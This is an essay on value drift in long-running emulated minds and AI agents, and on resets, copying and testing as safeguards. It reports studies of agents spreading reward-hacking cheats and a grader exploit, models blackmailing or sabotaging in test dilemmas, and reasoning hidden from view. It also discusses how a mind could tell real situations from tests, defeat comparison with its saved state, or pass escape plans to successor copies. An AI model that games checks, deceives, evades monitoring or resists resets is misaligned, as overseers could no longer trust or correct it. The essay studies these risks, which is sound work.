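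These results concern manner rather than values, and an imitation of a person should have favourites anyway. But they suggest that an annual rate of drift, like those for human traits, may be the wrong way to describe a model with fixed weights. If its behaviour shifts early and then stays stable, running it longer may change it little further until its operators retrain it.

### Goal drift

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for instance by trading shares or writing software. It shows goal drift if it departs from the goal its user set. Arike and colleagues describe early tests for goal drift in *Technical Report* (2025). They exposed agents to competing goals, or had them pursue a second goal for a while as a means to the first. Every model drifted to some degree, but the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens,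 or about half a day of the judge's thinking at the rate above.

The researchers traced some of this drift to pattern-matching. As the record of an agent's past actions grows, the agent becomes more likely to continue the pattern. This resembles habit, which can also lead a human to mistake a means for an end. The judge might clear easy cases first to make time for hard ones, and after some decades care mainly about clearing cases. But her habit would be stored in her brain, so it wouldn't disappear if a record were erased, as the agent's would.

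More recent agents are steadier. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund, and the agents mostly did so even under pressure to pursue something else. When agents continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already strayed from the goal, they often strayed too. The paper also notes that steadiness has a drawback, because AI systems' difficulty in sticking to a goal for long currently limits what a deceptive system could do.

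### Cheating that spreads between agents

Many copies of an imitation would probably work together, and a model that behaves well alone may behave badly in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve. In most experiments, agents could also read their teammates' earlier work. The table gives results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model Vaid used most.

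| Situation | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Saw only honest work | 4% |
| Saw a cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| Saw an accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
| Saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem in the same conversation, no earlier cheat shown | 32% |
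| Fresh agent with notes from one that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% |
| Fresh agent with notes from one that had seen no cheat | 32% |

The evidence suggests that an accepted cheat works both as permission to cheat and as instruction in how to do it. When lone agents read a single sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who saw neither that sentence nor any earlier work. Many agents also copied cheats marked as rejected, which showed them how to cheat but did not give them permission. A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82 per cent copied an accepted one.

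Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

People also break rules more readily when they see others do it with approval. Models may have learned this from human writing, though the similar behavior could have a different cause. The effect is also far from universal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. A person who joins in a fraud remembers it in the next job, but a new agent given only written notes behaved almost as if nothing had happened. Among the hedge-fund agents, bad conduct did continue after a handover, perhaps because they received a fuller record.

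The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind account of a similar case. A hundred agents working together on 71 open mathematical problems had solved 37 in about an hour when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the exploit spread through their shared library, and the group used it to get credit for the other 34. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure. According to Vaid, others reported the cheating but had no way to stop it.

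### Does character training carry over?

Over centuries, an imitation's good conduct would have to carry over to situations unlike any in its training. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4, using fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas | 15% |
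| Similar examples that also gave ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much text of that kind | about 1% |
| Examples of advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice examples contained about 1/28 as much text as the set in the row above and were much less like the test, but the model trained on them did better in a broader audit. Training on dilemmas close to the test could raise the test score without improving the model's behavior elsewhere.

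The team also trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. With enough of this material, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through further training by trial and error. This is some evidence that a character in a model's weights can persist through new experience, but the test was easy because the further training also rewarded harmless behaviour.

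Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' account, since they found their best methods after others had failed and don't treat a perfect score on their tests as a guarantee of safety.

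If these findings extend to imitations of individuals, operators should train the model on the judge's reasons as well as her rulings. But giving it her identity could weaken its safety training, since Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Claude models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they believe. An imitation might likewise describe the judge's principles accurately without acting on them.

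A model's written reasoning might not reveal the gap. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more important to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

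## When is a change of values a loss, and when is it learning?

An operator who could measure every change in a mind's values would still have to decide which changes to undo. In England in 1780, stealing five shillings' worth of goods from a shop was a hanging offence, and many decent judges saw nothing wrong with that. If engineers had emulated one of them and preserved his values perfectly, the emulation would still approve of those hangings today and would be unfit to judge anyone, even though it was faithful to its source. Preventing all change would stop a mind from correcting mistakes like this, but a mind that is able to correct its mistakes can also argue itself into new ones.

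Philosophers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly by imagining people who live for centuries or lose the ideals of their youth. These cases help an operator evaluate drift in an emulation, but not predict how large it would be.

### The nobleman who distrusted his later self

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in a few years. He plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

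Normally the person who received a promise can release the other from it, but Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably refuse, because the man who could have released her is, in a sense, gone. *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* explains the view of personal identity behind this. Two moments in a life can be directly linked, for example by a memory of an experience, an intention later carried out, or a lasting trait. Connectedness is the number and strength of these direct links, so it comes in degrees. Continuity is an unbroken chain of overlapping links. Parfit argues that these relations, rather than identity itself, matter in survival. It isn't irrational for a person to care less about their distant future, since fewer of their present hopes and ideals will survive into it.

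Suppose the emulated judge's direct links to her source fade by 1 per cent a year, as traits do in the decay model. The chain never breaks, so she remains continuous with her source for as long as she runs, but after three centuries hardly any of the original links are left.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, thinks Parfit's story is inconsistent. On Parfit's account, a promise binds only the self who makes it. Yet the young husband signs away land that a later self would inherit, and if that later self is effectively someone else, he has no right to do so. The wife will also have changed over twenty years, so perhaps she no longer has to keep her promise. The husband has lost his socialism but kept his memories, projects and other traits, so he should still have some right to release her.

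Suppose the judge, on the day of her scan, asks her operator to reset her if she ever comes to look down on slow humans, and to ignore anything she says against it later. Three subjective centuries pass, and she pleads with him not to reset her. Beck's point about the wife has little force here, because less than four months have passed for the operator and he is much the same man who promised. The complaint about the inheritance is stronger, because the judge has given away her later self's existence, whereas the Russian gave away only his later self's land. Her request seems a good enough reason to remove her from the court, but a much weaker reason to delete her.

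### Methuselah

The philosopher David Lewis considered a slower kind of replacement in "Survival and Identity" (1976), using the example of Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Bible. In Lewis's version, new memories crowd out old ones. The opinions and character Methuselah had at 90 have almost vanished by 220, and those he had at 220 by 350.

Lewis supposes for the sake of argument that connectedness lasts 137 years, and he counts every 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life as a person, so these persons overlap. At 300, Methuselah belongs to one who began at 163, another who is just beginning, and all those in between. The account builds persons out of person-stages, which are short-lived parts of a person that think and talk as the person does. Lewis (1983) defends these stages in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?*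 objects that it is highly implausible for a body to house a different person later just because it has lived long enough. Parfit's version avoids the awkward counting because it lets connectedness fade without a cut-off. On either version, a judge running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 137 years in 50 days.

Lewis adds that Methuselah grows wiser. If he replaces each opinion he started with by a better one, he ends with better values and none of his original ones. Steady learning can therefore replace all of a mind's values, and an operator who measured only the distance from the source would mistake it for loss.

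The postscripts also discuss a system of survival insurance from a science-fiction novel, in which technicians record people's minds from time to time and play the latest recording into a new body after a fatal accident. Lewis distinguishes between a weak desire that at least one of the people who share one's present stage survives and a strong desire that they all do. A stored recording satisfies only the weak desire. A judge who knew that her operator had kept a saved state from her first day might worry less about what happens to the running copy. The saved state would not reassure the people in her court, because the running copy decides their cases.

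### Would she want to go on?

Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that a life without end would be intolerable. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, whose heroine, Elina Makropulos, drinks an elixir and remains 42 for three hundred years. By then she is bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and she refuses another dose. Williams thought that categorical desires keep people going. These desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, give a person a reason to stay alive, rather than mattering only if she will be alive anyway.

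Williams argues that Elina faces a dilemma. If her character stays fixed, eventually everything that could interest someone of that character will have happened to her. If her character changes enough to keep her interested, it is unclear why she, at 42, should look forward to that future, because someone with different aims will be enjoying it. For an operator, a judge whose character stays fixed is the trustworthy one, but Williams predicts that she will stop caring about her cases.

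John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that many pleasures are repeatable. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove she can may never want to climb it again, but people go back to music, good meals, sex and prayer all their lives if they space them out. Fischer also saw no reason to judge a long life by a stricter standard than an ordinary one. People care at 20 about what will happen to them at 70, even though they change a great deal in between. According to IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler points out that Williams's argument concerns very long lives as much as endless ones, and nobody knows whether Elina's reaction at 342 is typical.

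Fischer seems right that boredom is not inevitable. Whether and how soon it comes probably depends on the person, and a judge who most wants to see justice done will not run out of disputes. Forgetting would help too, since a case she heard two centuries ago may feel new. But these replies don't answer the other half of the dilemma. If her interest lasts because her character keeps changing, an operator who prevents the change may make her bored.

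### The moral self

In 2014 Strohminger and Nichols, whose survey of patients' relatives came up earlier, asked volunteers whether a man was still the same person after a partial brain transplant. The volunteers judged him to have changed most if he lost his moral conscience, and less if he lost his memories or could no longer recognise objects.

The direction of the change also matters. Kevin Tobia (2015) told volunteers a version of the story of Phineas Gage, the railway foreman whose personality reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his head. The volunteers were more inclined to say he was no longer the same man when he went from kind to cruel than when he went from cruel to kind. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that liberals and conservatives disagreed about which changes revealed a person's true self, and each side tended to pick the changes it approved of.

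So it's risky to argue that a change is bad because the judge is "no longer herself". An operator who strongly feels that she isn't may only be expressing his disapproval of the change. The judge could likewise mistake any change she likes for an expression of her true self.

### Handing the question to a wiser self

Some proposals for safe AI depend on a mind changing its values. Nick Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for giving an AI a procedure to find its goal instead of stating the goal. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

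Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a procedure exact. Roughly, he defined an AI's goal as scoring highly on whatever measure of outcomes one particular person would write down after thinking in an imaginary setting, with an enormous computer and as much time as she liked. She could work with copies of herself, or design better thinkers and consult them. Because the definition is mathematical, the AI can reason about her likely answer without anyone running the whole process, as a programmer can reason about a program that would take too long to finish. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution, but knew of no earlier precise goal that was even "not terrible".

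The plan takes the judge's problem to an extreme. She would think for far longer than three centuries, no overseer would watch her, and the AI would act on her conclusion.

Stuart Armstrong, who has raised this worry for years, observes that "more thinking" can mean solving a particular problem or changing one's values. He would be fairly comfortable with ten copies of himself spending a subjective week each on ten theorems, which would take ten minutes at a speed-up of 1,000. Letting one copy think about morality for ten thousand years seems to him to invite drift. For cases in between, he would consider how long the copy thinks, what sort of problem it has, and how much information comes out. The theorems are safer partly because other people can check a proof without trusting its author, and they have no such check on a new moral outlook.

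Armstrong doubts that it would be enough for the copy to spend its first few years working out how to prevent drift. He says he has already found flaws in these schemes that other people hadn't expected, and a copy of him from before he noticed them would have gone in unprepared. He presumes there are more flaws.

Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagines how his own reflection might go:

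1. He wants to be more altruistic towards other people.
2. His altered self makes himself perfectly impartial between humans, and cares more about animals.
3. The next self can't justify ranking humans above animals, and cares equally about all sentient creatures.
4. Sentience proves hard to define, so he extends his concern to all living things.
5. Viruses blur the line between living and non-living, so he decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
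6. Anything might be beautiful to someone, so he values everything.
7. Animals kill each other and damage valuable rocks, so he sets out to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Readers found many flaws in Armstrong's example. Valuing everything worthwhile is circular, since it only means valuing whatever is valuable, and a self clever enough to rebuild its own motives ought to notice that. Valuing everything also doesn't require valuing everything equally. Armstrong answered that the example was only an illustration and that anyone who disliked it could substitute a different example of drift. He claims only that such drift is possible.

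However, readers did not agree on a rule that would have stopped it. Yudkowsky, commenting on the post, imagined showing the sequence to an AI as an example of what not to do, and the AI asking him to name the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it. One reader chose the first step and another chose the last.

### Four tests for endorsed change

*Approval by the earlier self.* The operator asks the judge's saved state from the first day whether it approves the change. This would stop Armstrong's sequence, but it would also preserve any prejudices the judge started with. One commenter on Armstrong's post noted that a committed racist would veto any future self who wasn't racist. The judge of 1780 might likewise veto a future self who opposed hanging thieves.

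The test can also pass changes it should stop. Another commenter proposed a simulated argument between the first self and the last, and a third asked how anyone would rule out hypnosis or clever manipulation. A saved state makes this worse because the operator can restore it and present the case afresh any number of times. If each version of the case has a 1 per cent chance of persuading her, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − .99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. To prevent this, the operator would have to count only her first answer.

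*Approval at each step.* Each version of the judge has to accept only the next one. Suppose she may accept gifts worth up to $20, and every year she raises the limit by 2 per cent in real terms. No single increase would trouble her, but after 300 years the limit is $20 × 1.02³⁰⁰, or about $7,600. A commenter suggested that no version should be more than two or three approved steps from the original, though the original could later change that number. This limits the drift, but each time the number is raised, her values can drift further.

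*Agreement among separately run copies.* If ten copies of the judge think about a question separately and reach the same answer, the answer is less likely to be an accident. How much less likely depends on whether their errors are independent. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of making a certain mistake, all ten would make it about once in ten million trials, but if the mistake came from a shared flaw, all ten could make it 20 per cent of the time. Wei Dai has warned that copies could pass philosophical errors to one another. Copies that never met could still develop the same bias from similar experiences. For example, ten judges who had each spent a century waiting for slow humans to finish speaking might all come to despise them.

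Armstrong worries that if trillions of different starting points led to only a thousand final moral views, the outcome would depend on the process of reflection and hardly at all on the values people started with. A commenter disagreed, since there may be far fewer satisfactory final views than starting points. People who do a sum correctly also get the same answer. An operator can't tell from convergence alone which of these explanations is right.

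Another test counts a change of values as learning if good evidence and valid argument produced it, regardless of who approves of the result. This seems closest to what people mean by learning, but in ethics valid arguments are too easy to find. Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved that certain principles for comparing populations of different sizes cannot all be true, although most people find each of them obvious. If a set of principles is inconsistent, anyone who accepts all but one of them has a valid argument against the one left out. Someone who started out believing them all could validly reason her way out of any of them, and which one she gave up might depend on which argument she read first.

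The test would also reject some harmless changes. For example, her husband's death might make the judge gentler with bereaved defendants. That change would come from an experience her earlier self had not had, rather than from an argument.

The table gives the likely verdicts on five changes.

| Change in the judge | Earlier self | Each step | Copies | Sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up long sentences after studying their effects | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
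| Loses a prejudice that her source held firmly | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Grows gentler after a bereavement | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Lets the gift limit creep up | Fail | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
| Comes to see slow humans as children | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

An operator who insisted on all four would block both harmful changes, but also two of the three good ones. That trade-off may be acceptable for a judge with great power, but it would be a bad one for a mind whose job was to improve on its source's moral views.

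### Whose values should count?

People who would defer to the later values argue that the later self has seen more. A commenter on Armstrong's post compared him to children who notice that adults care more about work than play and so try to avoid growing up. Another imagined an eighteenth-century man who rejects rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. On this view, the first self's objections shouldn't count until she has followed the arguments. Hanson is similarly willing to accept change in digital minds if it resembles the change humans would have gone through anyway.

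These examples persuade partly because most readers already side with the later self. Armstrong replies that torture could probably make him accept any values, so he sees no merit in future values merely because they grew out of his own. He wants his initial values to prevail wherever the conflict is large. Another reason to agree with him in the judge's case is that people accepted her authority because of the values she had on the day of her scan, and nobody asked them about her current ones.

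But those first values included a willingness to admit mistakes, so an operator who held her to every opinion she had that day would be overriding one of the things people trusted her for. A milder rule would restrict only her conduct, not her opinions. Human judges often apply laws they think are wrong while arguing publicly for reform. The emulated judge could likewise change her mind about prison, publish her reasons, and keep sentencing as before until people outside the court had accepted the change, though this would work only as long as she still cared about the rule.

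Others think no fact settles whether a change is a loss or learning. If there are moral truths, a change is learning when it brings the judge closer to them, and she should no more want to protect her present opinions than a mathematician should want to protect a false theorem. If there are none, "learning" may just mean change that somebody approves of, and the first judge, the last judge and the defendants may each approve of different things. Some philosophers answer that a person's real values are those she would hold after ideal reflection. But there are many ways to idealise someone, they may produce different values, and she would already need values to choose between them.

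Even on this last view, not every change is a matter of taste. If the judge hardened because she misread the crime figures, or because of a fault in her simulated hormones, the operator can identify what went wrong without first deciding what justice requires. The case is harder when her facts are right, her brain works as it should, and she and her first self still disagree. If the operator resets her then, he takes a side, and he can't reverse the decision unless he first saves the later judge's state.

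## Can resets, short runs and testing keep a mind close to its source?

An operator could limit drift by running each copy of the judge for no more than a week, then starting a new copy from her original scan. Each copy would stay close to the source, because slow drift does almost nothing in a week. But a longer project has to pass from copy to copy in notes, and the notes can drift even if the judge doesn't. Resets also do little about changes that happen within minutes, like the selfishness that power brought out in the money games.

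### Saving, testing and replacing

Shulman first suggests short runs as a way of getting more work out of an emulation. People do their best work when they are rested and interested, so an owner could save a worker's state at such a moment, start a copy of it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. He then argues that the same method could produce workers with trusted motives:

1. The operator saves the state of someone who seems trustworthy.
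2. He puts copies of that state through psychological tests and staged situations, and watches their software as they respond.
3. If they do well, he sets fresh copies to work. These begin with the same motives as the copies he tested, so the results should apply to them too.
4. He deletes each copy after a short time, before experience can change its values, and starts another from the saved state.

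Salamon gives a reason to want centuries of such work in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman. If one country led its rivals by four years, emulations running 1,000 times faster than humans could spend four thousand subjective years designing safety measures for advanced AI.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a stricter version in 2011. Operators would copy a brilliant, ethical scientist, a "Gandhi-Einstein", give the copy the mission of making the world safe, and reset it after every subjective hour. The copy could leave its successor nothing more complicated than a virtual book or library. Readers doubted that anyone could achieve much in an hour, and one suggested a week.

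Copying makes thorough tests possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, imagine holding thousands of conversations with copies of one person, including copies that are under stress, on drugs or have altered brain chemistry. Other copies could live for years in different surroundings. The most useful tests for the judge would probably be ones in which she believes she holds real power, since people seem to respond to power quickly.

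Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. Suppose the judge passes 1,000 varied tests. By a standard rule of thumb, her failure rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A century of one-week runs takes about 5,200 copies, so about 16 of them could fail. To bring that number below one, she would have to pass more than 15,600 tests. If each test lasted a week, the testing would take more than 300 subjective years, three times as long as the work, though many copies could take the tests at once.

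The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the work. Finnveden and colleagues point out that testers can't produce every situation. A mind that wanted to misbehave could wait for someone to show it the factors of an enormous number that nobody had yet factorised. It could check the factors by multiplying them, and it would know that its testers could not have faked them.

### A century in one-week runs

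The length of the run determines how much a copy can learn and how much of its time goes on catching up.

| Length of run | Copies per century | Calendar time per run at a speed-up of 1,000 | Share of run lost to one day's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 877,000 | 3.6 seconds | more than all of it |
| 1 week | 5,200 | 10 minutes | 14% |
| 1 year | 100 | 8.8 hours | 0.3% |
| 20 years | 5 | 7.3 days | 0.01% |

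One-week runs would prevent most of the dangers that build up slowly. At an annual stability of .99, a week lowers the correlation with the source only to .9998. A hormone fault that makes the judge 0.01 standard deviations more irritable each year would have changed her by only 0.0002 standard deviations by the time the operator replaced her. She would have no time to grow rigid, and most people can bear a week with little company.

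She also couldn't learn anything that takes years. If a new branch of law takes three years to master, no one-week copy will master it. Some skills can't be passed on in writing either. A judge who has watched one witness for months may sense that he is lying without being able to tell her successor how she knows.

Shulman's answer is to save a new state after the training and make the short-lived copies from that. Suppose the work requires ten such courses in a century. If each course starts from the state that finished the last one, the final judge is 30 years older than the source. If the correlation from one year to the next is .99, her correlation with the source is .74. If every course starts from the original scan, no judge is more than about three years older, and the correlation is .97. But each judge then knows only one of the ten subjects, so a case that required all ten would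 still need the older judge.

If only the judge were reset, her colleagues would know her a little better every Monday, while she would be meeting them for the first time. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky describes software that resets a whole community, including its virtual surroundings. Resetting everyone would keep the judge's friendships as they were on the day of the scan and stop the town from slowly developing values that none of its sources held.

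Karnofsky's resets happen when a particular thing changes, such as who is in power or which religion dominates, rather than on a fixed schedule. This leaves time for long learning, but the designers have to know in advance which changes to watch for. For example, if a town reset only when a judge took a bribe, its judges could come to despise humans without triggering a reset.

### What the notes carry

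Facts, precedents and written arguments can build up over thousands of resets. Suppose each copy of the judge adds a 500-word page to the notes and reads 250 words a minute for ten hours a day. After 300 copies, or less than six years of work, the notes take a full day to read. After 2,100 copies, or 40 years, they take the whole week, leaving no time for anything else. One of Armstrong's readers made the same objection and added that giving each copy more time to read would also give it more time to start resisting the reset.

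The judge could keep the notes to one day's reading by condensing them. At the LessWrong memo's prices, that reading would still account for about $1 billion of the $7 billion cost of a century. Condensing can also introduce drift. Her original principles are fairly safe, because every copy remembers them from her own life, but a rule she adopted in the tenth year exists only in the notes. If each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of distorting that rule, the chance that it survives the remaining 4,700 rewrites is .999⁴⁷⁰⁰, or just under 1 per cent.

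Finnveden and colleagues explain that operators can store every original page without error by keeping several digital copies and correcting any that differ. But the judge wouldn't have time to read 2.6 million words, so she would still depend on somebody's summary or index.

Short factual notes may be safer than a diary, judging by the handovers between language models described earlier, but the next copy learns less from them.

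### Do harmless questions stay harmless?

In 2017 several people argued online about whether anyone could ever prove a system of short runs safe. They were discussing Christiano's proposals for building an AI out of simulated human judgment. In the version they considered, a simulated person spends an hour on a question and can split it into smaller questions for other copies. One participant sketched how a proof might go:

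1. Start with the questions that could reach the system from the rest of the world.
2. Show that these are very unlikely to change the person's values much within an hour.
3. Show that the person never deliberately turns a harmless question into a harmful one.
4. Run each question many times with small random differences and take a vote, to remove any harm that arises by chance.
5. The sub-questions are then harmless, and so are the sub-questions of those, however far the splitting goes.

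The argument works well for the board game Go, because no board position will corrupt anyone and splitting a Go problem yields only smaller Go problems. The participant thought it also worked for mathematical conjectures, and perhaps for most single pages of ordinary text, but admitted that the reasoning was informal.

In step 2, "very unlikely" has to mean extremely unlikely. If every question splits into five and this continues for ten levels, the lowest level alone contains 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, questions. If the copy answering each one has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption, about ten copies would be corrupted. The other copies can outvote these if corruption occurs independently.

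Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a background in cryptography, doubted that voting would be enough. A simulated person might reach a mistaken philosophical conclusion and pass it on to the others. Voting removes a mistake that one copy makes by accident, but not one the person is prone to make, whether by nature or because living as a short-lived copy is so strange. Suppose the 900th judge concludes that an hour of her time matters more than an hour of a human's, because she experiences more in it. The 901st reads this, trusts it more than she would anyone else's view because a copy of herself wrote it, and builds on it.

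Wei Dai also pointed out that the system's outputs affect its later inputs. People act on its answers, and their next questions depend on what they learned, so the second batch of questions no longer meets the condition the proof started from. Someone could ask a series of innocent-looking questions and use the answers to compose a page that would corrupt the simulated person. Composing it might take only a model of the person and a fairly crude search for text that changes the model's answers.

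His deepest objection was that nobody has a theory that separates sound philosophy from unsound. He couldn't see how, without one, anyone could be sure that a mind would handle a new philosophical argument correctly. The theory might be a set of instructions for people to follow, but ordinary language is vague and people have undiscovered weaknesses. Or it might be a formal method for checking philosophical arguments, but that is far beyond present knowledge. He compared the problem to cryptography, where researchers took decades to define "secure" and the first public-key systems in use all turned out to be breakable. Nearly correct ideas about AI safety could do harm by making people feel safe.

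The participant who had sketched the proof accepted these as reasonable objections and thought the one about returning outputs was the most serious for the proof's structure. Wei Dai conceded that an argument of this kind might work if the system had no competitors. Neither thought the other had settled the matter. In the judge's case, their disagreement suggests that short runs are much safer for checking whether a contract meets a statute than for deciding what punishment is for. Armstrong would similarly trust his copies with theorems sooner than with morality.

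### Measuring drift against a saved state

Some work needs a mind that runs for decades. A saved state is useful here too, because it lets an operator question the same person as she was at the start, which no psychologist can do.

Suppose a tester gives 500 legal and moral questions to a judge's mind that has run for a century and to a fresh copy from its first day. They disagree on 60. To measure the noise, the tester gives the same questions to two fresh copies started on slightly different mornings, and they disagree with each other on 25. Roughly 35 of the 60 disagreements then reflect real change. Human retests can't separate noise from change as cleanly, because a person remembers the first test.

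The older judge could deliberately defeat this comparison, because she remembers being the younger one and can probably guess what the younger one would answer. She might also give the same answer but mean something else by it. For example, both judges may condemn bribery, though the older one no longer counts a generous gift from a friend as a bribe. Staged temptations would detect more changes than questions would, provided she didn't recognise them as tests.

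Another method is to let the younger copy judge the older. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that copies who know less should supervise copies who know more and approve each new idea before anyone acts on it. They also suggest having a limited AI system search for a short, accurate description of the older copy's views that would make the younger one object. A younger copy with only a week can't review a century of work, so it would depend heavily on that search.

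She may also reject a sound conclusion because she lacks the background to follow it, or accept a bad one because the older judge argues well. The arguments that changed the older judge could change her too. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore use many testers and reset everyone, testers included, if even a few raised the alarm. This safeguard fails if the argument persuades all the testers. A supervisor could instead watch for changes in part of the older judge's brain without hearing her arguments, but the neurons to watch may have changed too.

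Running several copies side by side is a good way to reveal accidental influences on their judgment. If ten copies acting as judges receive the same evidence in different orders and reach different verdicts, the order has influenced them, and they would probably agree that it shouldn't have. A majority vote can then remove some of the randomness. But suppose that after a century all ten are one standard deviation less patient than the source and differ from each other by only 0.2 standard deviations. Comparing them with one another would suggest that little had changed, and only a comparison with the saved state would reveal the shift. A change that all ten shared and had learned to hide could go undetected by all these checks.

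### Frozen mistakes and permanent regimes

If operators had saved the English judge of 1780 and restarted him from that saved copy every Monday, a lawyer might persuade him by Friday that it was wrong to hang a shoplifter. The next Monday's copy would approve of it again, and this could happen 5,200 times in a century. Reform becomes possible if each copy can pass the lawyer's argument to the next. But copies could pass on the mistaken insights that worried Wei Dai in the same way, and an operator who prevented this would also prevent moral progress.

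Frozen values are more dangerous in a government than in one court. Shulman notes that a ruler could copy a saved state billions of times to fill an army, a civil service and a police force, with perhaps one officer for every other resident. Frequent resets would stop the officers from ever changing their minds. He thinks such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well. It could also enforce treaties, because countries might admit inspectors more readily if they knew the inspectors would soon revert to a state saved before they saw any secrets.

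A human dictator eventually dies, and the successor may want something different. Finnveden and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on how much this matters. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that dictators who didn't age would last only about four years longer on average. If Sandberg is right, most dictators fall for other reasons, such as coups, and a police force whose loyalties never changed would prevent some of those.

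Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution with advanced AI could practically eliminate internal drift. When a hard case arose, it could start up its original judges and ask them. If an argument kept changing the judges' minds, the institution could keep it from them or, in the extreme, halt philosophy altogether. Even incoherent values would last if nobody was allowed to examine them. Their argument is strongest for an institution willing to stagnate, and much weaker for a mind whose job is to make discoveries.

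Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, calls such stability scary by default. He observes that a society can stay open for ages, then lose its openness in a few years and may never get another chance to regain it. Rivals could still attack a stable society, unless one power had already won or all of them had agreed to leave each other alone. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a milder design that resists all changes except those made through approved routes, such as voting or moral reflection. That would protect a constitution without fixing every opinion, as long as the voters are not themselves reset.

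### Does deleting a copy wrong it?

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe, the company puts her through fake escapes and bereavements, erases her memory after each bad choice, and returns her to whichever earlier state works best. It also deletes many copies of her. One stage of testing takes about 10 million subjective years. Bradley and Saad argue that if Emma is conscious, this treatment plausibly wrongs her in at least ten ways, including deception, brainwashing and killing.

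Bradley and Saad argue that the company can't justify the deletions as self-defence, because most of the deleted copies threatened nobody and the company created whatever danger there was. They don't claim that it is impossible to make such a mind safe ethically. Salamon accepts that moral objections might prevent this kind of testing, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems for human minds.

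Shulman's defence rests on consent and on what survival means. For someone who cares about psychological similarity, losing a one-day-old copy may be no worse than forgetting a night out. He cites a 2009 survey in which just over a third of philosophers thought a person would survive if a machine destroyed her body and built an exact duplicate elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought she would die. Under the one-week plan, the first view implies that the judge has a century of experiences that nobody remembers, while the second implies that she dies 5,200 times. The survey didn't ask about copies that exist at the same time, so it supports his view only indirectly.

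Consent is more convincing here than for the judge who pleads for her life after three hundred years, because a week-old copy is almost exactly the person who agreed, though she may still feel differently by the end of the week. If each copy had a 1 in 10,000 chance of secretly leaving her successors a plan to escape the resets, the chance that at least one of the 5,200 would do so is 1 − .9999⁵²⁰⁰, or about 41 per cent. Armstrong's readers raised this danger, and one said that the resets amounted to mass murder. Armstrong thought the resets hideously immoral and would consider them only because everyone else's lives were at stake.

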